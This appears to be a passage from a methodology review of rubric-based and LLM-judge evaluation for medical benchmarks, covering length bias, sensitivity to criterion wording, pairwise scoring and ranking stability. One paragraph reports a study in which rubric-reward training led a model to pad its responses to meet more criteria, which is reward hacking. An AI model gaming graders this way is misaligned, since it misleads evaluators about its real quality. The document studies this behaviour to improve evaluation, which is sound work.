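| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
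| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

Adjusting for length changes the winner on both benchmarks. KMed-31B drops from first to third on HealthBench Hard, and GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional. The adjusted ranking may also be wrong, because a correction based on length alone takes points from long answers that deserve them.

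KMed-31B's large drop may come from its training, which included rubric-based rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during such training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. On HealthBench, responses became 1.7 times as long. These are correlations, but they suggest that presence criteria need to be offset, for example by penalties for padding.

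Zhao and colleagues tested length more directly by asking two models for concise, normal or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. Scores (out of 1) rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Asking for detail changes what a model says as well as how much, so the figure combines both effects. When the researchers used this figure to adjust all ten models' scores for length, the ranking stayed the same on scenarios built from real laboratory reports and nearly the same on standardised ones (a rank correlation of 0.93). Length therefore doesn't always change a ranking, and it matters most when models have similar scores but write very different amounts.

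Pairwise comparison does not solve the problem, as the lawyers' reaction to longer answers shows. Checklists did better than a single score in FLASK's verbosity test, but the test only padded responses without adding content, and padding gives a response no new way to meet a criterion.

### Wording that shifts the verdict

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics from the criterion alone. The classifier did better than chance, which is not by itself a concern because some criteria are easier to meet than others. For example, one could guess without reading them that most responses avoid telling a patient with chest pain to wait until morning.

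Their other experiments are more worrying. In one, they reversed the meaning of a criterion without changing the response, so the verdict should have changed every time. It changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. In another, they gave the judge two responses for the same criterion, one written to meet it and one written to violate it. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

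The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses. Bagaria and colleagues say model capacity isn't the problem, but they tested only one judge. If a judge's errors are independent, one that gets both verdicts right 37.7% of the time gets each right about 61% of the time. The best judge on RuVerBench's research reports, which was 94.7% accurate, would get both right about 90% of the time.

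Better judges' scores still depend on features of a rubric that shouldn't matter. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbers of a rubric's levels while keeping their descriptions, so that the best level might be 1 instead of 5, and then converts the scores back. The change affected every judge tested to some degree. The instructions around a criterion also matter. The five judges used by Han and Kim had a macro F1 of 0.619 against physicians' verdicts with HealthBench's official grading prompt, and 0.681 with the plain criteria. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares six features of judge prompts, such as whether they tell the model it is an expert, and finds none that consistently raises agreement between judges, so there may be no safe style to adopt.

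None of these experiments measures the effect on model rankings. Wording that makes a judge stricter with every model lowers all the scores without changing their order. The order changes only if the wording affects some models' responses more than others', for example because one model tends to imply a point that the wording requires it to state. A judge that ignores the response gives every model the same verdict, which adds to the ties.

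### What a preference leaves out

Rubrics are still useful despite JudgmentBench's results, because an evaluator may need more than the winner of a comparison. Nagl accepts that the lawyers' pairwise judgments recovered the order better but still recommends rubrics for exams. In Germany, candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for a grade, and if they object to it, the examiner must reconsider. With only a preference, a candidate has nothing to dispute, and a student or a model's developer doesn't learn what to fix.

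Nor does a preference give an answer a grade of its own. JudgmentBench turns the pairwise judgments into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each quality level *q* has a strength θ:

P(*q* beats *r*) = e^θ_*q* / (e^θ_*q* + e^θ_*r*)

A win rate of 66.9% corresponds to a difference in strength of about 0.70. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero. They can't be used to set a pass mark, because the best of three dangerous answers would still rank first.

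The time saved by pairwise comparison also depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, so the lawyers gave as many pairwise judgments as rubric scores. But *n* answers make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. At the median times in JudgmentBench, comparing every pair of six answers takes about as long as scoring all six (15 comparisons or 6 scores, both about 28 minutes). With 20 answers, comparing every pair takes about four times as long as scoring. An evaluator can save time by comparing only some of the pairs, but loses some precision.

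### Do rankings survive a change of judge, rubric or weights?

Rankings of models are usually more stable than individual verdicts, as in Song and colleagues' test on writing tasks. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer help beyond what the user asked for, pairs of judges had a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.46 on single labels, but their rankings of the models had Spearman correlations of 0.64 to 0.89. On one type of task, changing the judge swapped two mid-ranked models but did not change the top one.

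Scores from an upgraded judge may not be comparable with the old judge's scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first running the new judge on a fixed set of responses that the old one has graded. If the new judge can no longer tell the responses apart, the developer shouldn't use it. If their order has changed, the old responses need regrading. A simple correction is enough only if all the scores have moved together.

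The effect of changing the rubric is harder to isolate, because the tasks usually change with it. Zhao and colleagues used separate rubrics for standardised scenarios and real laboratory reports, and the two rankings of ten models correlated at only 0.19. OpenEvidence, a medical system, ranked seventh on one and first on the other. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the rankings could be fairly similar or opposed. A cleaner test would have two teams write rubrics for the same tasks and apply both rubrics to the same responses.

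Changing the weights tends to reorder models whose scores were already close. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) combines several measures of how models adapt their style into one score, using weights chosen by judgment. The same four models ranked highest under every alternative weighting tested, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. The score isn't from a rubric, but it is calculated in the same way as a weighted rubric score.

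Weighting can also let a response with a serious weakness score highly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* proposes calculating how much of the total score a response keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. With 20 equally weighted criteria, such a response keeps 95%.

### How large a gap has to be

There is no general threshold for a meaningful difference between two models' scores, but an evaluator can estimate how much uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If both models answer the same *n* tasks and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of *s* across tasks, the standard error of the average difference is *s*/√*n*. The average difference should be at least about twice the standard error to be meaningful. If *s* were 30 points, the difference would need to be about 11 points for 30 tasks, 2.6 for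 the 525 in HealthBench Professional and 1.9 for the 1,000 in HealthBench Hard.

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is cruder than comparing their answers question by question, because it ignores that they answered the same questions. On the guideline questions, the intervals of the best and worst models overlap. But if one model missed eight questions that the other got right, and the other missed one that the first got right, coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Even that isn't convincing, because ten models make 45 pairs, and the most extreme pair will often show a gap this large by luck.

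A gap between two models can pass this test and still depend on the scoring method. KMed-31B's lead of 3.3 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard is above the hypothetical threshold of 1.9, but the length adjustment turns it into a deficit of 16 points. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 1,000 extra characters are worth nearly 6 points out of 100 on their benchmark. On their standardised scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 0.453 to Kimi K3's 0.442 before the adjustment and 0.407 to 0.456 after it.
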